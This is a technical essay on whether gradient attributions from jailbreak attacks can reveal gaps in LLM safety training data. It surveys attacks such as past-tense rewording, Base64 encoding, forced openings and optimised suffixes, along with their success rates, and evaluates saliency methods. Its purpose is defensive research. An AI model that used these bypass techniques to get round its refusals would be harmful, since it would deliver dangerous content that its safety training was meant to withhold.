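# Using attack gradients to find gaps in safety training data

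## Safety training, adversarial inputs and what a coverage gap is

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It answers a user by making this prediction repeatedly. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, it learns from a very large and varied body of text, including material that could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. During post-training, developers adjust the model on a far smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. Part of post-training, called safety fine-tuning, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

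Refusals learned this way work fairly well when someone asks for something harmful in plain words. They often fail when the request takes an unusual form, and researchers have written programs that search for such forms. Many of these programs use the model's gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The same gradients give each word of the input a score. If the high-scoring words belonged to kinds of text that the safety data lacks, developers could use attacks to find out what to add.

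### What safety fine-tuning trains on

In its simplest form the data is two piles of examples. One holds harmful requests, each with a refusal, and the other holds harmless requests, each with a helpful answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as

L = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r; θ) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a; θ)

Here x_h is a harmful request and y_r its refusal, x_b is a harmless request and y_a its answer, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted response. It is near zero when the model would almost certainly produce that response and large when it would not. Training changes θ in small steps to lower the total loss, and the weight α sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. The formula has no term for harm,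 so any rule the model forms for telling harmful requests from harmless ones has to come from the examples.

Developers usually add preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. Safety training today does not always teach the model to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 with refusal training but GPT-5 Thinking with safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the model's output is safe. Both methods train the model on a finite set of prompts.

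### Adversarial inputs and gradients

An adversarial input is one that someone builds or searches for to make a model fail. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack on a safety-trained model as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by sending a modified prompt P′ instead. In the paper's example, P is a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The modification may be a person's rewording or an adversarial suffix, a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that an optimiser appends to the request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) points out that such optimisers usually target only the first words of the answer. Making an agreeable opening likely is an easy goal to optimise, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from it.

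To see where the gradient comes in, one has to know that a model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). Everything after that is arithmetic, so one can ask how much the loss would change if one of those numbers changed a little. The answers for all the numbers of one token make up the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. If e is the embedding, g the gradient and δ a small change, then

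L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ

where g · δ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a toy embedding of two numbers, let L be large when a refusal is unlikely, and suppose the gradient at the word "did" is (3, −1). Raising the first number by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.03 and makes a refusal slightly less likely. Gradient saliency boils such a vector down to a single score for each token.

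The approximation holds only for small δ, and there is generally no real word at e + δ. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) avoids this problem by working only with embeddings. It uses adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the current model fails and training on them. The search looks for the δ that most increases the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a refusal, and the training step then corrects the model at that point. A suffix optimiser, however, must produce actual tokens. Swapping one token for another is a large jump, so the gradient estimate can be well off. The optimiser therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to find out which of them work.

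### A request in the past tense

Suppose a developer writes refusals only for requests in the present tense, and a user asks what tools people used to cut down stop signs. The answer would give the same information as if the user had asked in the present tense, but no training example is phrased like the question.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested the leading models of the time on harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 requests up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any rewriting drew a harmful answer. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88%, and it reached 57% with a single rewriting. Rewriting in the future tense reached 61%. They believe that past-tense requests lie outside the refusal data, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo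 on past-tense refusals did remove most or all of the failure. They also guess that refusals carry over from English to other languages, but not from one tense to another, because a model may represent the same request similarly in two languages but has to keep tenses distinct.

Later models have the same weakness. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 base prompts in English and Hausa. Their automated judge rated 15.6% of responses safe when the requests were in the past tense, 40.0% in the present and 57.2% in the future. The drop from present to past calls for careful interpretation because the models did not reliably refuse many of the requests, which include exam cheating and tax evasion, even in the present tense. That left fewer refusals for the past tense to remove. The contrast is clearer for GPT-5.1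 in English, where 61.7% of responses were safe in the present tense and 16.7% in the past.

### Three senses of coverage

A coverage gap is a kind of input, a response position or an internal feature that the safety data rarely or never represents.

The most familiar coverage gap is a missing kind of prompt, such as requests in the past tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, sorted the user prompts in three open post-training collections by whether the last sentence was a command or a question. Commands made up between 59% and 87%, depending on the collection and the training stage. These counts cover all the post-training data, not only the safety examples. A whole kind of situation can also be missing. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) finds, on small samples with one wording per task, that refusals learned in text do not always carry over when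 a current frontier model controls a robot. Other gaps arise while the data is being made. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops some harmful prompts from the refusal data because they never yield an acceptable refusal, so the model is not trained on the prompts for which a good refusal was hardest to produce. The data for harmless prompts can also end up sparser or less reliable than the refusals.

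Training data can also have gaps by response position, which are less obvious. A training example with a 50-token refusal trains the model on 50 predictions, one for each token given the text before it. In ordinary data, the first prediction begins the refusal and the other 49 continue it. As Qi and colleagues observe, people don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the data rarely includes examples of stopping after a harmful start. A developer could cover every tense and topic in the prompts and still have this gap.

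The third sense concerns features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to some recognisable property of the text. Researchers extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defines coverage "in feature space rather than prompt space". For a feature f and a data set D, the coverage c_f(D) is 1 if at least one example in D activates f, and 0 otherwise. Data is worth adding for features with c_f(D) = 0 that a judge model also rates as relevant to safety. The measure is coarse by design, since one activation counts as much as a thousand. It also treats each feature separately, so it can miss gaps in combinations of features. In the running example, a safety data set will probably contain some past-tense text (harmless history questions,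 say) and many harmful requests. Both features then count as covered, although no example combines them.

### Four explanations of a successful attack

Wei and colleagues proposed an early distinction between two ways in which safety training fails. In mismatched generalisation, pretraining gives the model an ability that the safety data does not cover. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of 32 harmful prompts when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and mostly could not read the requests, so the gap appeared only in the model that had the ability. In competing objectives, the attacker makes the model choose between refusing and doing something else that training has rewarded, such as following a harmless instruction about how the answer should begin. One such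 instruction worked on 22% of the prompts for GPT-4, against 6% when the prescribed opening was "Hello!". Wei and colleagues attribute this second failure to the training objective rather than to the data or the size of the model. However, they had no access to the companies' training data and call their confirmation indirect.

Given later work, it is useful to distinguish four explanations. Only the first describes a fault that developers can fix just by adding the missing kind of example.

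A coverage gap is mismatched generalisation described in terms of the safety training data, which contains no examples of a certain kind of request. If the gap is harmful requests phrased in the past tense, adding examples of refusals to such requests should fix it, and a modest number may be enough.

A learned shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found one in VLGuard, a safety data set for models that take images as well as text. Over 80% of its harmless questions begin with "what", while only harmful ones begin with "share". When the researchers reworded harmful questions to begin with "what", a model trained on the data answered 29% of them after one rewording, up from almost none, and more than half after three or more. VLGuard already has many harmful questions, and adding more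 like them would strengthen the pattern. Fixing it requires harmful questions with "what" and harmless ones with "share". Chen and colleagues prefer to drop the labelled refusals and use unlearning, which tries to remove the harmful knowledge from the model.

Shortcuts also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Xue and colleagues took the harmful requests in a training set, removed the harm and kept the rest of the wording. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these altered requests before safety fine-tuning and 71% after it, even though the training data included harmless examples. Data added to close a gap can therefore make a model refuse more harmless requests.

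A model-specific weakness belongs to one trained model and does not carry over to others trained on similar data. Hu and colleagues contrast it with a data-specific weakness, a failure on natural inputs that many models share because they learned from much the same text. They class most optimised suffixes as model-specific because, when they replayed attacks found on Llama 3 8B against five other models, the suffixes transferred much less well than natural-sounding prompts from a text generator. If they are right, this is a problem for the diagnostic, since gradient-based attacks are the most likely to expose a weakness peculiar to one training run. Transfer is a matter of degree, though. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna, the suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. They took the difference as a sign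 that newer models had been patched against known attacks.

The fourth explanation is a weakness caused by the training objective, which can persist even when the data is complete. Competing objectives are one example, and Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe another in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Given the first words of a refusal, a model already predicts the rest confidently before safety training, so the rest produces little gradient. The paper proves that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction stays below C√(2ε) for some constant C. Training on whole refusals therefore mainly changes the opening. The assumption of near-certainty is an idealisation, since the measured probabilities were nearer 0.5. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*,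 also find that the training signal weakens at later positions, but they give other reasons. Qi and colleagues attributed the same problem partly to training examples that nobody writes, so one weakness can come from both the data and the objective.

Gaps and shortcuts overlap even more, and failures on past-tense requests are an example. Klerings and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could pick out harmful requests from a model's internal activity about equally well in every grammatical form, with roughly 70% accuracy, so information about harm was still present. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, amplifying one feature for commands turned every harmful answer to a non-command into a refusal, whereas amplifying random features did so 18% of the time. That looks like a shortcut in which the model refuses if a request is both harmful and phrased as a command. But changing the training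 data also reduced the failures, as it would for a gap. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model twice, once with safety prompts that were all commands and once with the same prompts in varied forms, and gave each request ten tries. Varying the forms cut past-tense failures from 58% to 10% but raised failures on commands from 0% to 23%, probably because fewer of the safety examples were commands while the rest of the training data was still mostly commands.

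Those runs also raise doubt about whether tense alone describes the gap. The past-tense prompts were questions rather than commands, so tense and grammatical mood had changed together. After training on commands alone, the model failed on 38% of present-tense questions. With no safety examples, it failed on 86% of past-tense questions and 38% of commands, so part of the difference existed before any refusal data was added. A high saliency score on the word "did" would have reflected a real weakness but suggested too narrow a repair.

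### What the diagnostic needs

For an attack's gradients to serve as a guide to new safety data, four things have to hold.

1. The gradient points to what caused the failure. Accuracy tests of attribution (any method that divides responsibility for an output among its possible sources) bear on this, for instance by planting a known cause and checking whether the method finds it. So do internal measurements, in which researchers amplify a feature or swap activations between two runs and watch whether the refusal comes back.
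2. That thing corresponds to thin data. Researchers can compare the words in successful attacks with the training set, or audit the set directly. Experiments with image classifiers help with the prior question of whether adversarial inputs come from the data at all, because there researchers can rebuild the training set and train again.
3. Somebody can write suitable examples. A past-tense question is easy to write and easy to label, and so is its harmless twin. A meaningless suffix is not a kind of request that anyone makes. The studies that bear on this use saliency to steer the writing of new examples.
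4. Training on those examples protects against attacks not yet seen. Only retraining experiments can settle this, and only if they test on attacks that played no part in choosing the data.

The past-tense case gives fair support to the third step and partial support to the second. It gives none to the first, because people found that weakness by rewording requests, not by following a gradient. The fourth step can also succeed without showing that the gradient helped, because varied examples often make a retrained model more resistant to new attacks wherever they come from. Testing whether the gradient helped requires comparing that model with one retrained on an equal number of examples chosen without it.

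## How gradient attribution is computed and how accurate it proves

There are several ways to turn a token's gradient into a single saliency score, and they can rank the same tokens in different orders. The ranking also depends on which output one takes the gradient of, so two accounts of which words made an attack work can disagree even if both have the arithmetic right. (Some attribution methods do without this gradient: a dominance score measures how far a suffix takes over the model's attention, and other methods score training examples.)

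### From a gradient to a score

Let F be the quantity to explain, for instance the log-probability of a particular answer. Write e for the embedding of one token and g for the gradient of F with respect to it. The simplest score is the gradient norm, the length of g:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

The gradient norm measures how fast F changes when the token's embedding moves slightly in the direction that affects F most. It is never negative, so it does not show whether the token raises or lowers F.

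Gradient times input combines the gradient with the embedding itself:

e · g

This score can be positive or negative. If F were linear, replacing the token's embedding with zeros would lower F by exactly e · g, so the score estimates how much the token contributes to F compared with a zero embedding.

Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (0, 3), and token B has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 1). The gradient norms are 3 for A and about 1.41 for B, so the norm ranks A first. Gradient times input gives A a score of 1×0 + 0×3 = 0 and B a score of 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, so it ranks B first. Changing A's second embedding value would change F strongly, but that value is zero, so it adds nothing to A's score.

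A suffix optimiser needs a third quantity, the estimated effect of swapping the current token for another one with embedding e′:

F(e′) − F(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

Putting B in A's place gives (1, 1) · (0, 3) = 3. The optimiser would therefore treat the position as promising, even though gradient times input scores the current token as irrelevant. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that make language models malfunction, notes that such estimates are most accurate close to the current embedding. An optimiser can tolerate the errors because it tests its shortlist on the model, as *ADAPT* (2026) describes, but a saliency map read directly from the gradient doesn't include that check.

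Two further methods look beyond the single point where the input happens to lie. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input N times and averages the scores:

(1/N) Σ s(x + n_k)

Here x is the whole input, s is one of the scores above and each n_k is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. The average evens out erratic jumps in the gradient. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, uses a whole path of points:

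(e − b) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

Here b is the token's embedding in a baseline input, which represents the absence of information, and g(α) is the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the real input. The token's score is the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, multiplied by the distance covered. The scores of all tokens add up to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline, a property called completeness.

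The same paper uses the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) to show why a path is needed. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that gradient times input is also 0. Yet moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output by 1. Along that path the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. In practice, one samples the gradient at a limited number of points along the path. With 32 evenly spaced midpoints the example still gives exactly 1, but with five it gives 0.8 or 1.2, depending on which slope one assigns to the corner at x = 1.

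Language models have flat regions of this kind. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.999, the derivative is 0.001, and the gradients at all the input tokens shrink accordingly. The attribution map can therefore be faintest for the requests that the model is most likely to refuse.

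Even a complete attribution depends on the choice of method. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is F = min(h, c), where h is how harmful a request looks and c is how much it looks like a command. The experiments on grammatical mood by Klerings and colleagues suggested a similar relationship. With h = 3, c = 1 and a baseline of zero for both, F is 1, and integrated gradients assigns all of it to c. A method from economics introduces the two quantities in each possible order and averages their contributions, which gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function in general terms and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. A developer who saw only the integrated gradients result would learn nothing about the role of harm.

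### The problem of the baseline

A black picture is a natural baseline for images, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros for text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that gradients near the zero baseline are large and dominate the average, even though language models aren't trained on inputs like these. In one of the paper's examples, integrated gradients gave disproportionate scores to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the meaning. The paper concludes that the method performs poorly on large language models.

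*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the baseline problem by using a model that learns to fill in masked tokens. Training puts the mask in every position and teaches the model to treat it as missing information, so the path from mask to real token stays close to inputs the model was trained on. Most of the chat models that suffix optimisers attack predict the next token instead and have no equivalent of the mask, so applying integrated gradients to them means using a baseline that has no learned meaning for the model.

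### The attacker's loss and the refusal decision

All these formulas need an F. A suffix optimiser typically works on the log-probability of a compliant opening, so its gradients explain that opening. A developer who wants to know why the model did not refuse needs the margin between the two responses:

F = log P(refusal | x) − log P(compliance | x)

Gradients of the attacker's objective and of the margin can single out different words. For example, if the gradient at a token is (2, 1) for the log-probability of the compliant opening and (2, 0) for that of the refusal, the attacker's objective gives the token a score of about 2.24, the norm of the first gradient. The margin, which is the refusal's log-probability minus the compliant opening's, has gradient (0, −1) and gives the token a score of 1. Most of the first score reflects something that favours both responses alike, perhaps that the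 request is in English and calls for a full sentence.

When the two responses begin with different tokens, using the margin also keeps the gradient from shrinking just because the model is nearly certain to refuse. The log-probabilities of the two tokens share a normalising term, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the difference between their logits. Flat regions deeper in the network can still make the gradient small.

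*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients to a margin of this form, with a preferred and a dispreferred answer in place of refusal and compliance. It added up the entries for each token to get a signed score, then checked the scores by removing tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions testing truthfulness, removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially raised the preference for the better answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while removing the most positive ones lowered it. The signs were therefore informative there, despite the baseline problem and a path of only five steps. However, the questions were not attacks, and the answers were fixed in advance, whereas an attacked model can refuse or comply in many ways.

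### Early checks on image classifiers

Much of the doubt about saliency maps goes back to work on images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a minimal requirement, that a map should change when the model loses what it has learned. One test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The other shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

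The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the picture long afterwards. The outline persists because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient is. In text, a token whose embedding has a large norm could similarly get a larger score from gradient times input.

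Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the outcome. If an image contains a single digit on a blank background, the map for a random network may highlight the digit, just as the map for a good network should. They built tasks in which the correct map for a good network would look visibly different from a random network's. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed as well, and its maps highlighted the relevant object. They concluded that the checks may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. Failing on well-chosen tasks shows that a method does not depend on the model, but a method that passes may still identify the wrong cause.

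### Deletion tests and planted causes

A stricter test removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of this test in 2017. If the output barely changes, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered input may be unlike anything in its training data. They found no experiment that could distinguish these explanations, so they argued from formal properties such as completeness instead.

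Later work on language models supports them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that an attribution method can score higher because the test leaves more of the text in place, and it proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount. *ICE* (2026) finds that results depend on the model, the task, the language and the way the input is altered. For one model on French text, gradient attribution had a faithfulness score of 73.4% and attention 59.6%, while for another on German text attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7% to 80.4%. The test is also weaker on long inputs, which matters because jailbreak prompts are often longer than a sentence. The measured effects stayed below 2.1 percentage points on full film reviews but reached 11.8 on single sentences.

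A method can also do well on deletion tests while missing most of what matters. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest in posts from a hate-speech data set. This reduced the classifier's accuracy a lot because the method had found explicit slurs and other toxic keywords, but it overlooked words that were hateful only in context. That bias is a problem for safety data because refusal training usually covers the obvious vocabulary already.

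Researchers can remove much of the ambiguity by planting the cause themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this for text classifiers by adding artificial word patterns that gave away the label to the training data, then checking whether four common saliency methods ranked the planted words at the top. The results depended heavily on how the methods were configured, and some settings that earlier work had dismissed did better than the recommended ones. Without a planted shortcut, a developer could not have known which setting to trust.

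Unlike the researchers in that experiment, someone looking for a coverage gap does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models that verifiably relied on a planted artefact, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who had not been told about it. Feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples all proved ineffective, and did worst on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also falsely indicated that the model depended on artefacts it did not use.

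In contrast to other work, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown artefacts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of method. But its approach compares explanations from models with and without the artefact. Developers could do something similar by training one model with a type of safety example and one without it, though they would first need to suspect which type to test.

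### Accuracy on attacked language models

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) provide a direct test in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They assembled conversations in which a user leads a language model to an unsafe answer over several turns, then looked for the turns and phrases responsible. To label these without using gradients, they replaced one turn or phrase at a time with neutral filler, let the model answer again, and had a judge model rate the new replies. They counted a passage as strong evidence if replacing it lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if the score fell by between 0.25 and 0.40. They then trained a probe, a separate text model of about 400 million parameters, to predict the labels.

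The comparison methods were gradient times input and integrated gradients, computed for 146 conversations on the attacked models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. Both methods used gradients of F, the average log-likelihood of the first unsafe reply. Integrated gradients used a zero embedding as its baseline.

| Method | Responsible turn ranked first (%) | Average precision, turns | Average precision, phrases | AUROC, phrases |
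|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 83.5 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 94.4 |
| Gradient times input | 71.6 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |

AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen character from a responsible phrase scores higher than one from a phrase that made no difference, so 50 is no better than guessing. Average precision is higher when a method ranks responsible passages near the top. The gradient methods' average precision scores for phrases, 85.0 and 82.5, are close to the 82.4 or so that a random order would score, because 82.4% of the characters in the test belonged to responsible phrases.

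The probe had an advantage because it learned from labels made in the same way as the test labels. This helps explain its score of 94.4, but not why the gradient methods did little better than guessing. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while the labels record the effect of removing a whole phrase, and that the two can differ if the effect is spread over the phrase or has levelled off.

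Their set-up may have added to the problem. They kept only positive contributions, so any tokens with negative scores were tied, and they used a zero baseline, which has the drawbacks that *Jacobian Scopes* describes. Attributing a long reply directly to the prompt also reduces accuracy. A prompt word may matter because it changed the first words of the reply, which then shaped the rest, and direct attribution misses this indirect effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced influence through the generated words as well and won all 40 of its comparisons on two question-answering sets, with an average improvement of 11%. Finally, the test used the likelihood of the unsafe reply, not the margin between refusing and complying, so it doesn't show how well the margin would have done.

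Gradient times input was somewhat useful for identifying whole turns, ranking a responsible turn first in 71.6% of cases. When the researchers used the probe to choose 15% of the user's words to delete, its classification changed from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of conversations. When they kept the selected turns but shuffled the positions of the deletions within them, the classification still changed in 44.0%, so finding the right turn may account for most of the effect.

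Another of their experiments shows that alarming words can be a poor guide to what makes a model reply unsafely. They deleted 15% of the user's words and had the attacked models answer again. The final reply became safe in 84.3% of cases when the deleted words were selected by the probe, 49.5% when they were selected at random, and 33.5% when they came from a list of risky terms. A method that concentrates on toxic keywords, as integrated gradients did on the hate-speech posts, would have missed most of the words that led to these unsafe replies.

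### When the first token gives nothing away

Computing gradients for a whole reply is expensive, and a tempting economy is to use only its first token. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, explain when this fails. They studied models that take images as well as text, and attacks that alter an image almost invisibly so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Such a model converts the image into a sequence of image tokens. Suppose the reply the attacker wants starts with the same token as the reply the model would naturally give, for example "I". The paper proves that in this case

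∇ log P(first token | altered image) = ∇ log P(first token | clean image) + O(ε)

where ε is the size of the alteration and O(ε) stands for a term that shrinks along with it. The gradient at the altered image is then nearly the same as at the clean one. It reflects what makes "I" a likely opening in general and contains almost no information about the attack.

In plain text, a refusal and a compliant answer can also start with the same word, as in "I can't" and "I can". Computing the margin between two whole openings avoids this problem as long as the openings differ somewhere. The proof assumes a small alteration, and an adversarial suffix is not small, so for text the proof provides an intuition, not a guarantee.

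Zhang and colleagues replace the first token's probability with the hidden state h₁, the list of numbers in the model's last layer from which it predicts that token. Each image token gets the score

‖∇ ‖h₁‖ ‖

that is, the norm of the gradient of the hidden state's length. The hidden state can carry information about the rest of the reply that the first token's probability hides. The paper also proves that the resulting ranking approximately matches the one from the whole reply's loss, on the assumptions that the attack succeeded and that the model behaves almost linearly near the input.

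The hidden-state score works well as a defence. Masking the 5% of image tokens it ranked highest cut the average success of one family of attacks from over 90% to below 2% on each of three models. Masking most other short stretches of the image had made little difference, so the gradient had evidently found tokens that the attack needed. However, the score's advantage over the first-token method is smaller than the theory suggests. Both methods left 0.91% of attacks successful when the two openings differed. When the openings coincided, the situation the hidden-state score was designed for, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded with it, compared with 30.91% with the first-token score. These percentages are consistent with a set of 110 cases, which would make the difference seven attacks.

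The first token is an unreliable signal in other ways. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the model's confidence in its first token to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. Low confidence indicated one type of attack on Llama 2 7B, with an AUROC of 0.89. On Vicuna 7B the AUROC for the same attack was 0.17, meaning the model was usually more confident on attack prompts than on harmless ones.

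### Stable scores and correct scores

One can also address these weaknesses by attributing the output to internal features instead of using input gradients. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 2 7B Chat with transcoders, networks that imitate part of each layer using a dictionary of features. They paired harmless prompts with jailbreak prompts and measured how far the attribution shifted between the two. On ten pairs, the mean shift was 3.995 (standard deviation 1.834) for the gradient method and 0.217 (standard deviation 0.073) for the transcoders. They describe the transcoder estimates as 18 times more stable.

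Eighteen is the ratio of the two methods' means, and it does not measure stability because the methods use different scales. The spread was about 46% of the mean for gradients and 34% for transcoders, a modest difference for ten pairs. A small spread also does not imply accuracy. A method that returned the same number for every pair would have no spread but would be useless. These pairs differed in topic and type of attack, so an accurate measure might well vary between them.

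The comparison had no known right answer to check either method against. Wagle and colleagues came closest to such a check with the four attacks, out of 30, that succeeded. For each one, they switched off the three features that had become most active under the attack, and the model still did not refuse. They infer that the attacks work through many features at once. The three features may instead have been the wrong ones, and four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

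### Maps aggregated over many attacks

Averaging hundreds of these unreliable maps cancels random error, but not an error that every map shares. For example, one could sort the tokens of many attacks into categories, such as punctuation, verbs or words near the end, and compute each category's average share of the total saliency. If integrated gradients inflates early tokens in each prompt, they will still look important in the average. Averaging signed scores can also hide a real effect, because a word that pushes towards compliance in half of the attacks and towards refusal in the other half will average out to about zero.

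The shares are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) measured which tokens in optimiser-generated prompts most influenced the output, and found that punctuation and nouns mattered most, as they did in ordinary prompts. If, hypothetically, punctuation had 40% of the saliency in a collection of suffixes and 38% in natural requests of similar length, only the extra two percentage points could be related to the attacks. Failed attacks are also a useful comparison, since they contain the same kind of odd strings but don't have the effect.

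A short list of top tokens may also leave out most of what an attack needs. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) examined garbled prompts that an optimiser had built to affect a model in the same way as a given natural prompt. The researchers replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word placeholder and measured how much the model's output distribution shifted. The shifts were generally larger than in natural prompts, and in several models hardly any token was dispensable, although the researchers had expected a few meaningful tokens to matter and the rest to be filler. Those prompts were not jailbreaks, and the altered images that Zhang and colleagues studied did depend on a few tokens, so whether a few tokens dominate has to be measured for each kind of attack.

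With a suitable comparison, an aggregated map can suggest that attacks on a model rely on a particular turn, position or class of word more than harmless prompts do. Researchers can test this by deleting or replacing that text in attacks they did not use for the map and checking whether the model refuses again. So far, the evidence is stronger for hypotheses about larger units, such as turns, than for those about individual words.

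The map cannot show whether the safety data is thin at those places, because saliency has no fixed relation to the number of training examples. In the VLGuard data that *Safety Mirage* examined, only harmful questions began with "share", so that word could score high in a model trained on this data because it is common in the refusal examples. A past-tense "did" could score just as high because it is rare in them. Telling these cases apart requires counting the training examples that contain each word.

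## What image-classifier experiments say about the cause of adversarial examples

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or ship. Researchers can retrain an image classifier on altered data far more easily than they can retrain a large language model. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The attacker adds a perturbation, a change to the pixels that people hardly notice. Usually, each pixel may change by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps.

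### Useful patterns that people do not see

Many researchers used to regard adversarial examples as accidents of high-dimensional inputs or of chance variation in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the class. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

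E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and a feature's usefulness is its value times the correct label, averaged over all pictures. If ear shape is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, its average is 1. A perturbation that can shift it by at most 0.1 lowers the average only to 0.9, so ear shape is robustly useful. A faint texture might average 0.5 on ordinary pictures, which helps the classifier, but an attacker who can shift it by as much as 2 can lower the average to −1.5, so that it favors the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both features because they are useful, whether or not they are robust.

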